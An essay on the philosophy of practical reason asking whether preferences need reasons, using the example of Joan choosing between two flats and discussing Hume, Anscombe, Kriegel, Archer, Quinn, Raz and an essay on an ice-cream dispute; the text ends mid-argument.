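# Do Preferences Need Reasons?

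## What it means to ask for a reason for a preference

To prefer one thing to another is to want it more, or to favour it over the other. People have many preferences that they cannot explain. Suppose Joan is choosing between two flats, one in Elm Street and one in Mill Street, that have the same rent, the same number of rooms and the same distance from her work. She wants the one in Mill Street, and when a friend asks why, she can only answer that she prefers it. Some philosophers think such a preference is acceptable without a reason. Others think Joan needs a reason for it, or even a reason that she can state to other people.

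Joan's friend may be asking for any of four things. She may want to know what caused the preference. Perhaps the Mill Street flat smelled of the floor polish in Joan's grandmother's house, and the smell put Joan in a good mood without her noticing, though it doesn't count in the flat's favour. The friend may instead want to know which features Joan was responding to as points in the flat's favour. Joan may have taken it to be the quieter of the two without quite forming the thought. The friend may want to know what in fact counts in favour of the flat, such as a newer boiler, which doesn't explain Joan's preference because she never looked at it. Or she may be asking whether Joan can put any of this into words that another person would understand.

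To mark these differences, philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an act or attitude, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations on which a person acted or formed a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) adds explanatory reasons, which may explain what someone did without favouring it or having guided her. An earlier edition of the entry illustrates these distinctions with Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so Othello has no normative reason to kill her. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason is the fact that he believes she has betrayed him.

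A normative reason need not be decisive. A joke's being funny is a reason to tell it, even if it will also embarrass someone, which is a reason to keep quiet. A reason for a preference must also distinguish between the things compared. Running water is a reason to want the Mill Street flat, but not a reason to prefer it to an Elm Street flat that also has running water.

Most of this literature concerns reasons for acting, but reasons seem to favour attitudes too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a coming election is a reason both to register to vote and to fear that things will get worse. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, point out that people can justify or criticise an emotion by the reasons for it, even though they do not usually arrive at it by deliberating. If preferences are like fear in this respect, Joan may have a reason for hers even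 though she never weighed anything up.

### Preference and desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are evaluations because they concern what is valuable, usually in connection with what to do. They are subjective because they belong to someone, so "Joan prefers Mill Street" is a different claim from "Mill Street is better". They are comparative because they rank one item against another, whereas a desire may be for a single thing. Joan could prefer the Mill Street flat to another while wanting neither very much.

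Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the most widely held theory as the view that a person who desires something is disposed to do whatever they believe is likely to bring it about. Other theories hold that the person is disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be the case, or that it appears good to them. T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire in which a person's attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in favour of the thing.

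If wanting the Mill Street flat is only a disposition to sign the lease, Joan can want it without seeing any merit in it. But if wanting it consists in its appearing good to her, she must see some good in it, and the remaining question is whether the flat really has that good.

There is a similar disagreement about preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, finds four concepts of preference in everyday speech:

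- An enjoyment comparison: his dog prefers ground beef to dry food because it enjoys the beef more.
- A comparative evaluation: a politician who prefers one policy to another judges it superior, in some respect or all told.
- Favouring: an employer who gives preference to members of a racial minority improves their chances, and need not like them better or think them superior.
- A choice ranking: a waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer soup or salad wants to know only which she chooses.

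When Joan says "I prefer it", she could mean that she likes the Mill Street flat more, that she judges it to be better, or just that she intends to sign its lease.

Hausman argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total comparative evaluations, which rank the alternatives by everything the person judges relevant. His example is Margaret Thatcher, who might object to government provision of health care on ideological grounds but favour strengthening the National Health Service on political grounds. To reach a total ranking, she has to settle the conflict. Richard Bradley, in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), likewise takes preferences to be all-things-considered judgements about which of two prospects is more desirable. Erik Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, rejected Hausman's account and denied that economists need an explicit definition of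 this kind. Hausman (2024) defended his account in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*.

If a preference is a judgement that takes in everything relevant, an unexplained preference is still possible, because a ranking of this kind can rest partly on whim. It looks odd, though, since the judgement seems to require that Joan found something relevant. On an account that ties preference less closely to judgement, Joan prefers whatever is more desirable in the light of all her attitudes, whether or not she has ever judged the matter. Both accounts fit the broad sense of "prefer", which is to want or favour one thing over another.

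A preference is instrumental when a person wants a thing as a means to something else, and final when she wants it for its own sake. A preference can be both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. Philosophers also describe realizer desires, in which the thing wanted is an instance of the end rather than a means to it. Someone who wants to be civil may want to refrain from shouting at a drunk under the window, because refraining is a way of being civil.

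Giving a reason for a preference often means pointing to another preference. Philip Pettit, whose view was set out in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, holds that people form preferences among prospects because of the properties they think those prospects have. For example, someone may want her living room pink rather than grey because she prefers pink to grey, which are properties that many other things could have. Similarly, a preference for quiet could be Joan's reason for preferring Mill Street, whereas "because I prefer it" gives no reason. But her friend can then ask why she prefers quiet. Joan may want quiet in order to sleep, and sleep in order to work, but she will probably eventually come to something she wants for its own sake. The philosophical dispute is mostly about preferences for things wanted for their own sake.

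### Four meanings of "no reason"

To say that Joan has no reason for her preference may mean only that she has a further aim she hasn't mentioned. For example, she may prefer Mill Street because a man she hopes to meet again lives there, which she would rather not tell her friend. Her preference is then instrumental, and she knows what it is for.

Joan cannot give a reason for her preference, but she may have a tacit one, which she responds to without being able to put it into words. She has rented many flats, and in the stairwell at Mill Street she recognised the sort of building where neighbours leave each other in peace, though she could not say what she had recognised.

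It may mean that the preference is brute, which is to say that it is a final preference and she has no reason for it, stated or unstated. She wants to live in the Mill Street flat for its own sake, and not because of any feature of the flat.

Or it may mean that she prefers Mill Street against the reasons she accepts. Joan agrees that Elm Street is sunnier, thinks it is the better flat overall, and wants Mill Street anyway. Philosophers call the corresponding failure in action akrasia, or weakness of will. Wallace and Kiesewetter give the example of a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to work on a conference paper. Such a person recognizes the reasons but does not follow them.

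A friend who hears only "I just prefer it" cannot tell these cases apart. When Joan cannot explain her preference so that others understand it, the preference is illegible. It may be brute or rest on a tacit reason, and Joan herself may not know which. The forum post *Preferences are confusing* argues from everyday cases that people know few of their own preferences by introspection. Someone who eats steamed broccoli can tell at once whether she likes it. Before her first taste of durian, she can do little more than guess from how often she has liked new foods. It is harder still to know whether she likes her job, because finding out may take months and other things interfere. For example, she may be tired from the work or from mould in her apartment. One commenter replied that none of this need be confusion, since a person may have to decide what she prefers when something is so complicated.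 The post offers no measurements, but a preference about a flat is surely more like one about a job than one about broccoli.

Varying the case sometimes helps. If Joan would lose interest in Mill Street on hearing that the man had moved away, her preference served an aim. If she goes on to prefer every flat with a certain kind of stairwell, the stairwell at least causes her preference. It is her reason only if she responds to it as something in the flat's favour, which can be hard to establish. The smell of floor polish could produce an equally regular pattern without being her reason.

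### Three kinds of validity

Suppose the friend now asks whether Joan's preference is valid. She might mean that it is free from irrationality. Some philosophers understand rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes. By that standard, a brute preference may be faultless, but a preference that goes against Joan's own judgement is not. Philosophers disagree about whether a preference can also be irrational because of its object. The friend might instead mean that the preference can justify action by giving Joan a normative reason to sign the lease. Or she might mean that other people ought to give the preference some weight when they decide what to do.

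Bernard Williams devised a case in which a man's preference seems rational but not justified. The man orders a gin and tonic and is given a glass of petrol and ice. He believes it is gin and wants to drink it, and his attitudes are coherent. Objectivists, who hold that normative reasons depend only on the facts, say he has no reason to drink. Perspectivists, who hold that reasons depend partly on what a person believes, reply that his reasonable mistake does give him a reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. So the inference from "not irrational" to "justified" is safe only if perspectivists are right. The reverse inference can also fail. Suppose Joan judges Elm Street the better flat but still wants Mill Street, and that, unknown to her, Elm Street has damp in the walls. The facts then favour the flat she prefers, but her preference still conflicts with her own judgement.

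Whether a preference gives someone a claim on other people is a separate question. Joan may be justified in taking the Mill Street flat for herself, but it does not follow that her brother must give up the flat he likes better to share it with her. One might argue that he should give her preference weight because satisfying it would make her better off, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers think that satisfying just any preference constitutes well-being. Amartya Sen has also argued that people choose partly from commitments such as traditions and moral maxims, so what a person chooses need not show what is good for her. There may also be claims that do not depend on the merits of the preference. A friend who is certain that Joan is choosing the worse flat still has no right to sign the other lease in her name, because the choice is Joan's.

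### Four positions

Philosophers also differ about where normative reasons come from. On the desire-based view, all reasons for action come from what the agent wants, or would want under certain conditions. For example, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go because he wants to dance. On the value-based view, reasons come from what is good about the thing wanted, so Ronnie's reason would come from whatever makes dancing worthwhile.

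There are four main positions on whether a preference needs a reason. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume hold that a final preference needs no reason, and that a preference can be criticised only for inconsistency or for resting on a false belief. Others hold that wanting must be based on reasons, so a person who wants something must see some good in it and be able to describe that good, in what Elizabeth Anscombe called a desirability characterisation. A third group holds that wanting, loving or committing oneself to something can itself give a person a new reason. A fourth holds that a person may have good reasons for a preference without being able to state them.

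## The view that preferences need no reasons

Philosophers who think that Joan's preference needs no reason usually start from David Hume's account of the passions, his word for desires and emotions. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume attacked the common belief that reason and passion conflict, and that people are virtuous to the extent that they follow reason. He argued that reason alone cannot move anyone to act, and therefore cannot oppose a passion.

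Hume held that reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers what causes what. Neither kind motivates a person unless she already cares about something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Learning that thick walls keep out noise won't make Joan want a flat with thick walls if she doesn't mind noise. Hume concluded that reasoning cannot oppose a passion, because it cannot motivate anyone by itself.

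Hume's next argument bears more directly on whether a preference can be mistaken. A belief represents things as being a certain way, so it is false if they are not that way. He thought a passion represents nothing. When he is angry, his anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. Because a passion is not a copy of anything, it cannot conflict with the truth.

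Hume allowed that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when someone fears a burglar who isn't there, or the person may choose means that will not achieve her end. Even then, he thought, it is strictly the judgement that is at fault. In his example, he wants a fruit because he believes it tastes excellent, and he stops wanting it once someone convinces him that it doesn't. Similarly, if Joan wants the Mill Street flat because she believes it is quiet, and there is a nightclub underneath, her friend can correct the belief. If she has made no such mistake, there is nothing for reason to correct. Hume accepted this even for someone who would rather the world were destroyed than have his finger scratched.

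He also held that people can prefer what they admit is less good for them without going against reason. So Joan could think Elm Street would be better for her, want Mill Street anyway, and not be irrational. This is more permissive than the view that rationality is coherence.

Joan may still feel that reason favours the sunnier flat. Hume argued that some desires, such as kindness to children or a general wish for what is good, are so calm that people mistake them for reasoning. On his account, Joan just has two desires, a calm one for comfort and a stronger one for Mill Street.

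The weakest part of the argument is the claim that passions represent nothing. Joan's preference is surely about the two flats, and anger is usually directed at somebody. A follower of Hume can instead defend the narrower claim that beliefs and desires have opposite "directions of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. If it rains on Joan's picnic, her belief that the day would be dry was false, but her wish for a dry day was only disappointed. This claim is easier to defend but proves less, because an attitude may be at fault without being false. It also faces a problem if wanting something is partly a matter of its seeming good, since appearances can mislead.

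Even if Hume's argument succeeds, it shows only that Joan's preference is not irrational. Hume wrote that the understanding can "neither justify nor condemn" a passion that involves no mistake about facts or means, so reason cannot support her preference any more than it can fault it. The argument does not show that Joan has a normative reason to sign the lease, or that her brother has a reason to take her preference into account.

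### The regress of reasons

Another argument for the view starts from what happens when someone keeps asking why. Suppose that Joan's answers lead from quiet to sleep to work, and that she wants to work because she is translating a novel and would like to finish it. Her friend asks why she wants to finish it, and Joan has no further answer. The argument generalises from cases like this:

1. Suppose that every want needs a reason.
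2. To give a reason for wanting something is to cite something else that one wants, which the first thing would bring about or be an instance of.
3. By step 1, that further want also needs a reason, which will cite yet another want.
4. The chain cannot go on for ever, because a person has only so many wants. It cannot circle back either, because a want cannot support itself.
5. So each chain ends in a want for which the person has no reason.

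Anyone who still accepts step 1 must then say that nobody's wants are justified, since every want depends on a want that lacks the reason it needs. Defenders of brute preferences think it more likely that step 1 is false.

Hume's account of motivation supports step 2. He argued that knowing one thing causes another makes no difference to a person who is indifferent to both, so a fact about causes can affect what she wants only through something she already wants. Similarly, a person who wants to do something only as a means to an end becomes indifferent to it when she finds that it will not work.

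However, opponents can resist step 2. If someone asked Joan why she wants to avoid toothache, she would probably answer that it hurts. This mentions a feature of toothache, not a further thing that she wants. If that feature is a reason, her desire to avoid toothache has a reason even though it doesn't depend on another want. The regress would then show only that chains of wants come to an end. The stronger conclusion also requires the premise that only wants can supply reasons for wants, which the value-based view denies. A Humean would answer that the hurting matters to Joan only because she dislikes it.

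The argument also does not show which of Joan's preferences need no reason. Her preference for Mill Street might come at the end of a chain, or it might have a reason she hasn't yet found. But if step 2 is right, having a final preference without a reason cannot be irrational in general, or everyone who wants anything would be irrational. Like Hume's argument about representation, this one concerns freedom from irrationality. It gives some support to the idea that final preferences can justify action, because it would be strange if Joan's wish to finish the novel could justify her working but had no justifying force of its own. But this assumes that her work is justified, which a sceptic about reasons would deny.

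### Justification by default

A similar regress arises for beliefs. Joan believes the bank is shut because she believes it is Sunday, and she believes it is Sunday because of what her phone shows. If she keeps giving reasons, she will come to a belief that she can't support with another. Few people conclude from this that people may believe whatever they like.

In *Justifying Desires* (2013), the philosopher Uriah Kriegel used theories of justified belief to make a stronger claim about desire than Hume's. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs, such as those about one's present experience, need no support from other beliefs and support the rest. Coherentists hold that beliefs support one another by fitting together. Gilbert Harman proposed instead that every belief is justified to some degree simply because the person has it, and stays justified unless there is a special reason to give it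 up.

Kriegel suggests that desires, too, are justified from the start and can only lose that justification. He calls a desire justified if it makes acting on it reasonable. Most theories require a desire to pass a test first, such as deriving from a desire for what is necessarily good, or fitting with the person's other desires. On Kriegel's view, anyone who wants to do something has a normative reason to do it, just because she wants to. If a man feels like scratching his ear, that is enough to make scratching it reasonable, however trivial the desire is.

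A familiar position is that a person has a reason to act only if she has some relevant desire. Kriegel claims that such a desire is also sufficient to give her a reason, though only a prima facie one, which other considerations may defeat. For example, there is a prima facie case for helping an old lady across a busy road, even if she turns out to be on her way to murder someone. Kriegel says that almost nobody has defended the claim that desire is sufficient, and he describes his own case for it as exploratory and his belief in it as limited.

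Kriegel's main argument that desires are justified by default draws on a comparison with scepticism about the external world. If beliefs start out unjustified, it is very hard to show that anyone is justified in believing in an external world, but if they start out justified, one only has to show that there is no special reason to stop believing in it. Kriegel thinks moral philosophers have created a similar difficulty for themselves. People are plainly justified in wanting not to commit genocide, he argues, but theories that require every desire to pass a test can't explain why. He thinks treating desires as justified by default removes this problem.

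A foundationalist could answer that the desire not to commit genocide is as good a foundation as any desire could be. A more serious objection, which Kriegel raises himself, is that a desire to commit genocide would then provide reasons too. He gives the case of Jean Kambanda, the prime minister of Rwanda during the 1994 genocide. It seems absurd that Kambanda's desire to incite the killing gave him a reason to do so.

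Kriegel first responds that Kambanda did have a reason, but that other reasons overwhelmingly outweighed it. If it seems that he had no reason at all, Kriegel replies, intuition may be too coarse to tell a negligible reason from none. He also suggests that something may have cancelled the reason. Evidence can be outweighed or cancelled too. A thermometer reading is outweighed if several better thermometers disagree with it, but it stops being evidence at all if the thermometer turns out to be a toy.

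If only another of Kambanda's desires could cancel his reason to kill, then a man whose desires were all murderous would have an undefeated reason to kill. If something else could cancel it, such as the victims' suffering, then some of what justifies or forbids an act doesn't come from the agent's desires. Kriegel can accept this, because he claims only that desires are one source of reasons. But he says a great advantage of his view is that it removes the mystery about where reasons come from, and if there are other sources, it removes only part of that mystery.

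Unlike Hume's argument, Kriegel's would establish that a preference can justify action. Joan would have a reason to take the Mill Street flat even if her preference for it were brute, although a leaking roof might easily defeat that reason. His argument doesn't show that her preference would give other people a reason as well.

### Replacing a desire with a coin

Other philosophers compare desires to perceptions. When Joan seems to see rain, she has a reason to believe it is raining. They argue that, similarly, when she wants to live in Mill Street, living there appears good to her, and this appearance is a reason to intend to live there.

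Comparing preferences to perceptions has an advantage over comparing them to beliefs, because both preferences and perceptions can conflict without making a person irrational. A person who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is irrational. But someone who has resolved to eat less cake may, without being irrational, want a slice at a party and also want to refuse it. Similarly, a stick half under water looks bent but feels straight, and it still looks bent after one has felt it.

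In *Do Desires Provide Reasons?*, Avery Archer argues that the comparison still fails. Earlier critics such as David Velleman denied that a desire represents its object as good, arguing that small children want things before they have any concept of what is worth wanting. Archer is willing to grant that desires represent their objects as good, but denies that they therefore give reasons.

His argument depends on whether something arbitrary could take the place of a perception or a desire. Suppose that Archer is in a windowless room and uses a counting rhyme, "eeny, meeny, miny, moe", to decide whether it is raining. The rhyme lands on rain, but that is no evidence of rain, so it would be irrational for him to believe that it is raining. Seeing the rain would have made the belief reasonable, so the rhyme can't take the place of the perception.

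Now suppose he is sitting under a tree and a small branch is about to fall within reach. He has no reason to catch it and no reason not to. If he wants to catch it and decides to do so, he isn't being irrational. If he has no desire either way and decides to catch it because of a coin flip, he isn't being irrational either. Archer says the same about a choice between throwing a stone into a pond, throwing a branch in, and doing neither. He concludes that a coin or a rhyme can always replace a desire without making the resulting intention any less rational, and so that desires don't give reasons in the way perceptions do.

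One might object that people flip the coin only if they already want to do one thing or the other, and that this background desire justifies the choice. Archer replies that perception does not work like this. If someone can see through a thin curtain only that it is raining, snowing or sleeting, a counting rhyme that lands on snow doesn't entitle them to believe that it is snowing. If a general desire plus a coin could justify a particular intention, desires would again be unlike perceptions. He thinks the background desire may explain why someone flips the coin but doesn't justify anything.

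Archer's argument is weakened by the fact that nothing counts against the act in any of his examples. When there are no reasons on either side, anything is permissible, so a desire could supply a small reason without changing what is permissible. To detect such a reason, we need a case in which something counts against the act. If the Mill Street flat cost ten pounds a month more, it would be sensible for Joan to pay the extra if she wanted that flat, but foolish if she had no preference and a coin toss had picked it. Her desire therefore seems to supply a reason that the coin toss doesn't. Archer could reply that the difference lies in the pleasure she would take in the flat, or her disappointment at losing it. If Joan expected neither to enjoy the flat nor to miss it, it would be much less clear that her preference alone justified paying the extra.

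Archer's argument rules out one way of inferring "Joan has a reason to choose it" from "Joan wants it". But it does not refute Kriegel, who makes a comparison with belief and doesn't rely on desires representing anything as good. It is also compatible with the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that a desire can give a reason because of how it feels.

### The ice-cream dialogue

The therapist Daystar Eld gives a popular defence of unexplained preferences in *You are not too "irrational" to know your preferences* (2024). The essay responds to people who use the word "irrational" to shame their partners, friends or children out of what they want.

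In the essay's main example, Ash and Bryce are walking home from dinner when Ash sees an ice-cream shop and wants to go in. Bryce asks why, and Ash says the ice cream will be tasty. Bryce objects that it is only sugar and dairy that people evolved to enjoy, that it may make Ash gain weight and die sooner, and that the money would do more good spent on malaria nets. Ash agrees but still wants it, and Bryce calls this stupid. When Bryce demands a reason later in the essay, Ash says that ice cream tastes good and will make Ash happy. Bryce says that these are not reasons for having ice cream in particular, and asks whether something healthier but equally tasty would do. Ash says maybe, but wants the ice cream.

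For Daystar Eld, rationality means avoiding false beliefs and acting to fulfil one's goals as far as possible. A critic who calls someone irrational therefore has to understand that person's goals and know something relevant that the person doesn't. On this view, wants are feelings and, like hunger, can't be incorrect. For example, someone may simply want a partner to wash the dishes sometimes, even if the partner earns five times as much and has less time to spare. But if the person insists that a partner who won't wash up can't love them, they have formed a belief, which may be false, and perhaps issued an ultimatum that will end a relationship they value.

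This view is close to Hume's and has the same limits. It may show that Ash's want is not irrational. To conclude that the want also gives Ash some reason to buy the ice cream, we must assume that fulfilling one's goals is what makes an action reasonable. That assumption is part of the essay's definition of rationality, but the essay contains no argument for it.

Daystar Eld also argues that a preference doesn't have to be legible, or explainable to others, to be valid. Much of what people know is hard to put into words, and listeners misunderstand or forget part of what they hear. The essay therefore limits the role of legibility: "Legibility is for planning and coordination. It is not for justification." One can accept much of this without thinking that preferences need no reasons. If Ash has a tacit reason, Bryce's failure to understand it doesn't make it a worse one.

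Legibility helps with planning. A sorbet will do if Ash wants something cold, but not if Ash wants to sit in the shop where they first met. Bryce can't look for a good alternative without knowing which it is. So his question about a healthier substitute would have been useful if he had been trying to find something they would both like. His mistake was to treat Ash's inability to answer it as a defect in the preference.

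Daystar Eld holds that preferences need no defense, but that the models, predictions, and actions that follow from them may need one, especially actions that affect other people. One person's wants do not override another's by default, and others may judge someone who can't explain herself, or find that they can't cooperate with her. The essay treats not wanting something as always a sufficient reason to refuse it, but it doesn't claim that other people must help Ash get the ice cream. It therefore does not establish that a preference obliges other people to do anything beyond accepting a refusal.

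Several readers objected that wants are not so separate from beliefs. One pointed out that tastes change with experience. A person may dislike ice cream flavoured with puerh, a fermented tea, at first and come to like it after a few more tries. She may also like it more because people she admires eat it, or stop liking it after an illness. Another reader argued that the sudden pull towards an ice-cream shop contains a prediction. On this account, a smoker's craving combines a simple liking for the feel of smoking with an expectation that another cigarette will be good to have, and that expectation conflicts with everything the smoker knows. A third reader answered that the expectation may be correct in the short term, since the cigarette will make the smoker feel better for a while.

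Daystar Eld agreed that preferences change with experience, and replied that this is compatible with the essay. A person can acquire a taste for pizza over the years, but she can't decide mid-bite not to like it. The essay also allows that the beliefs and predictions behind a want may be false, and that correcting them can change how someone feels. It claims only that the want itself is not false.

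This reply works well for a want that disappears once the person learns the truth, like Hume's desire for the fruit. It is less clear what to say about the smoker, who still craves the cigarette after accepting that it will do him more harm than good. Hume seems to have been too optimistic in thinking that passions disappear as soon as people see their mistake. But the stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, and nobody calls her irrational for that. If cravings are like this, the smoker is not irrational for having one, though he may be irrational for lighting the cigarette.

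Another reader suggested replacing the ice cream with methamphetamine, which makes Bryce look like a good friend trying to prevent a serious mistake. Daystar Eld replied that the reasons against taking methamphetamine are far stronger, so Ash would be much more irrational to choose it, but that choosing it is still separate from wanting it. The same distinction makes Bryce partly right, because his points about Ash's health and the malaria nets are relevant to whether Ash should buy the ice cream, even if they don't show that anything is wrong with wanting it.

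## The view that wanting must answer to reasons

Other philosophers think that nobody can want a thing without finding something appealing about it. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what for, he replies that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. Someone might then ask whether the mud is a symbol, whether he finds it delightful, or whether he would like to have something of his own. Anscombe thought he would be talking nonsense if he rejected all these suggestions and replied that philosophers have shown that people can want anything, and that he happens to want this.

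A follower of Hume might answer that the man could at least go and get some mud. Anscombe agreed that trying to get something is the most basic sign of wanting it. She also agreed that if he kept the mud near him and fought off anyone who came to take it, his want would begin to make sense, because he would seem to want to own it. But getting a thing is not always enough to show that someone wanted it. In another of her examples, a man suddenly says that he wants a pin, though not for anything. When somebody gives him one, he smiles, says that his want is satisfied, puts the pin down and forgets about it. He may only have wanted to see whether anyone would bother to fetch him one.

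These men fail to give a desirability characterisation, a description that shows what they see as good in the thing. A questioner can go on asking "What for?" until she gets one, and then the question no longer has a point. If Joan says she wants to lie in the bath because it is pleasant, it would be odd to ask what the pleasure is for. Anscombe thought many other descriptions could also end the questioning, such as that something is fitting for a person in one's position. But "it's a good thing to have" could not, because it leaves out what is good about the thing.

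A description can end the questioning without showing that the thing is good. Joan may want the Mill Street flat for its quiet even though there is a nightclub underneath. Anscombe also discussed Satan in *Paradise Lost*, who makes evil his good. If asked what was good about its being evil, he could answer that in choosing it he keeps his freedom and submits to nobody. That makes his want understandable, but it doesn't make evil worth choosing. Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, points out that for Anscombe the thing wanted need not be good, but the good that the person sees in it must really be a form of good. A man who wants mud because he wrongly believes it will cure his rheumatism has an intelligible want, since health is a real good, but he wouldn't have one if all he could say was that the mud is brown.

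### Intelligibility or justification

Readers disagree about what Anscombe's examples are meant to establish. Bond takes her to be stating a condition for making sense of the idea that someone wants something. On this reading, nobody can yet tell whether the man wants mud, but there would be nothing wrong with his wanting it.

Others take her to be describing what goes on in the mind of anyone who wants something. Alex Gregory cites her for the view that people desire to act only in ways they believe are good in some respect. Philosophers call these views "the guise of the good" and often apply them to intentional action as well as desire. *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* (Kirwin, 2023) reports that most recent authors ask whether the agent sees any good in her action. Kirwin suspects that this is partly misleading, because a full understanding of intentional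 action can't come from the agent's point of view alone.

Boswell, in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* (2018), draws on Anscombe's question "Why did you do that?" to explain what it is to act for a reason. In his example, Dave kneels because of unconscious beliefs and drives. A psychoanalyst could explain the kneeling, but Dave has no answer to the question, so in the full sense that interests Boswell, he has no reason for kneeling.

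None of these readings makes the examples an argument about justification. Satan's want passes Anscombe's test, but few people would say that this justifies what he does. The examples also don't count against Joan's preference. People might doubt that the man wants a pin, but nobody will doubt that Joan wants a flat, because everyone understands why a person would want one. Anscombe also allowed that people can act intentionally without a reason, as when someone doodles for no particular reason. Donald Bruckner has since used her test for a different purpose, to decide which desires count towards a person's well-being.

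### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn's *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993) contains a case about justification, in which he imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. The state is only this disposition. Quinn thought it might help explain causally why he turned on a particular radio, but that it would not "make the act sensible". He would not have even a weak reason to turn the radio on, although doing so would have no downside for him.

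The case is a problem for the view that desires give reasons and are only dispositions to act. On that view, Quinn would desire to turn on radios and so would have a reason to do it. He concluded that a disposition to act can't justify an action by itself, and that the person must also think the action leads to something good or away from something bad. He left open whether the disposition was a desire.

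Quinn gave no argument for his verdict on the case. Smithies and Weiss try to supply one in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*. They propose a "reflective access constraint", on which a person has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for her to believe, on the basis of reflection, that she has a reason to do it. The constraint applies to reasons that make an action rational given what the person knows, not to reasons that only a better-informed adviser could see. Suppose the radio man reflects that he doesn't feel like listening to the radio, he doesn't enjoy turning radios on, and nobody benefits. The only reasonable conclusion is that he has no reason to turn them on, so the constraint implies that he has none.

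They support the constraint with an example from the philosopher Ned Block. A man forms beliefs about objects in a part of his visual field where he has no conscious sight. The beliefs are reliable, but he doesn't know this. When it occurs to him that there is an X in front of him, he seems to have no reason to believe it. The constraint explains why, since he could find no such reason by reflecting. Smithies and Weiss think the constraint also explains what is wrong with doing something while doubting that it is rational. If people could have good reasons that they could not rationally believe they had, acting this way might sometimes be perfectly rational.

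People can satisfy the constraint without being able to state their reasons. Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson have the same evidence that Moriarty committed the murder, but only Holmes can work out what it shows. The evidence also makes it rational for Watson to believe that Moriarty did it, although he can't reach that belief in the right way. Similarly, Joan might have a reason for preferring Mill Street that she can't put into words.

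To apply the constraint, Smithies and Weiss must show that the radio man's disposition would not strike him on reflection as a reason. They say that he can discover it only by watching what he does, and that being disposed to do something doesn't count in favour of doing it. But if a radio man knew of his disposition without watching himself, only their second claim would apply, and that claim is very close to the verdict they are trying to support. Kriegel, who thinks that wanting to do something is enough to give a person a reason to do it, could say that the radio man has a reason as weak as the reason to scratch an itchy ear, or that he doesn't really want to turn on radios.

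Smithies and Weiss themselves think the man doesn't want to turn on radios, because he has no feelings about it. If he felt attracted to turning them on for its own sake, he would have some reason to do it, and would not need a further reason for the attraction. Likewise, they say that the man in Donald Davidson's example, who has a yen to drink a can of paint, has a reason to drink it but a much stronger reason not to, because it would make him sick. An urge to vomit is different, since it makes vomiting seem inevitable without making it attractive.

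So they agree with Quinn's verdict but explain it differently. They think that if Joan feels attracted to living in Mill Street for its own sake, that attraction gives her a reason to live there. Quinn thinks she has a reason only if she also believes there is some good in living there. They object that a hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it can't form beliefs about value. They also cite Huckleberry Finn, whose sympathy for Jim, an escaped slave, gives him a good reason to help Jim even though he believes he morally ought to turn him in. A defender of the value-based view could answer that Huck's reason is what Jim stands to lose, and that sympathy makes Huck aware of it.

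Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, object that Quinn's case leaves out too much. If the man's arm just shoots out when he passes a radio, rather as some people salivate when they pass a hot-dog stand, he has no desire to turn on radios. A Humean can agree, because desires usually involve more than one disposition. For example, someone who wants coffee ice cream will think about it, plan how to get it and notice when a shop sells it. If the radio man has a full set of dispositions like these, Copp and Sobel think he does want to turn on radios, much as a baby wants its mother to cuddle it. They add that it would not help to give the first man the recurring thought that it would be nice if every radio were on, since this would only make him more obsessed.

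Smithies and Weiss's radio man acts on his beliefs, so his behavior is not a mere reflex. He enters a room because he believes there are radios in it, and stays out if he believes they are wired to explosives. It is still hard to believe that he has a reason to turn on radios, so this objection does not overturn Quinn's verdict that he has none, though Quinn may be wrong about why.

### Counting a want twice

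Joseph Raz offered a more general argument that wants do not give reasons. Chang, in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, reconstructs it in two steps. The first is that any desire that can justify an action already rests on reasons for wanting the thing. Raz sets aside urges, which assail people and are outside their control. An urge cannot justify an action, just as a drinks machine's tendency to release a can when someone inserts a dollar cannot justify releasing the can. Other desires are a person's own because she believes that what she wants is good in some particular way. For example, someone can want to finish her holiday shopping without feeling anything about it, but she would stop wanting to if she came to think there was nothing good in doing so.

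The second step is that the desire can't add another reason. Suppose Joan wants the Mill Street flat because it is quiet. If she listed both "it is quiet" and "I want it, because it is quiet" as points in its favour, she would be counting the quiet twice.

The first step has a gap, because a belief that there are reasons may be false. Chang suggests how Raz might fill it. If a desire could exist without real reasons behind it, a person could have such a desire but, however rational she was, could never recognise that it lacked reasons while she had it. That may be less odd than it sounds, since a man can want a fruit because he wrongly believes it is delicious, even though he can't recognise his mistake and go on wanting the fruit. Raz's conclusion may not need the stronger claim that desires require real reasons, though. If there is nothing good about the fruit, it is hard to see how wanting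 it because of a false belief could give the man a reason that the fruit itself does not.

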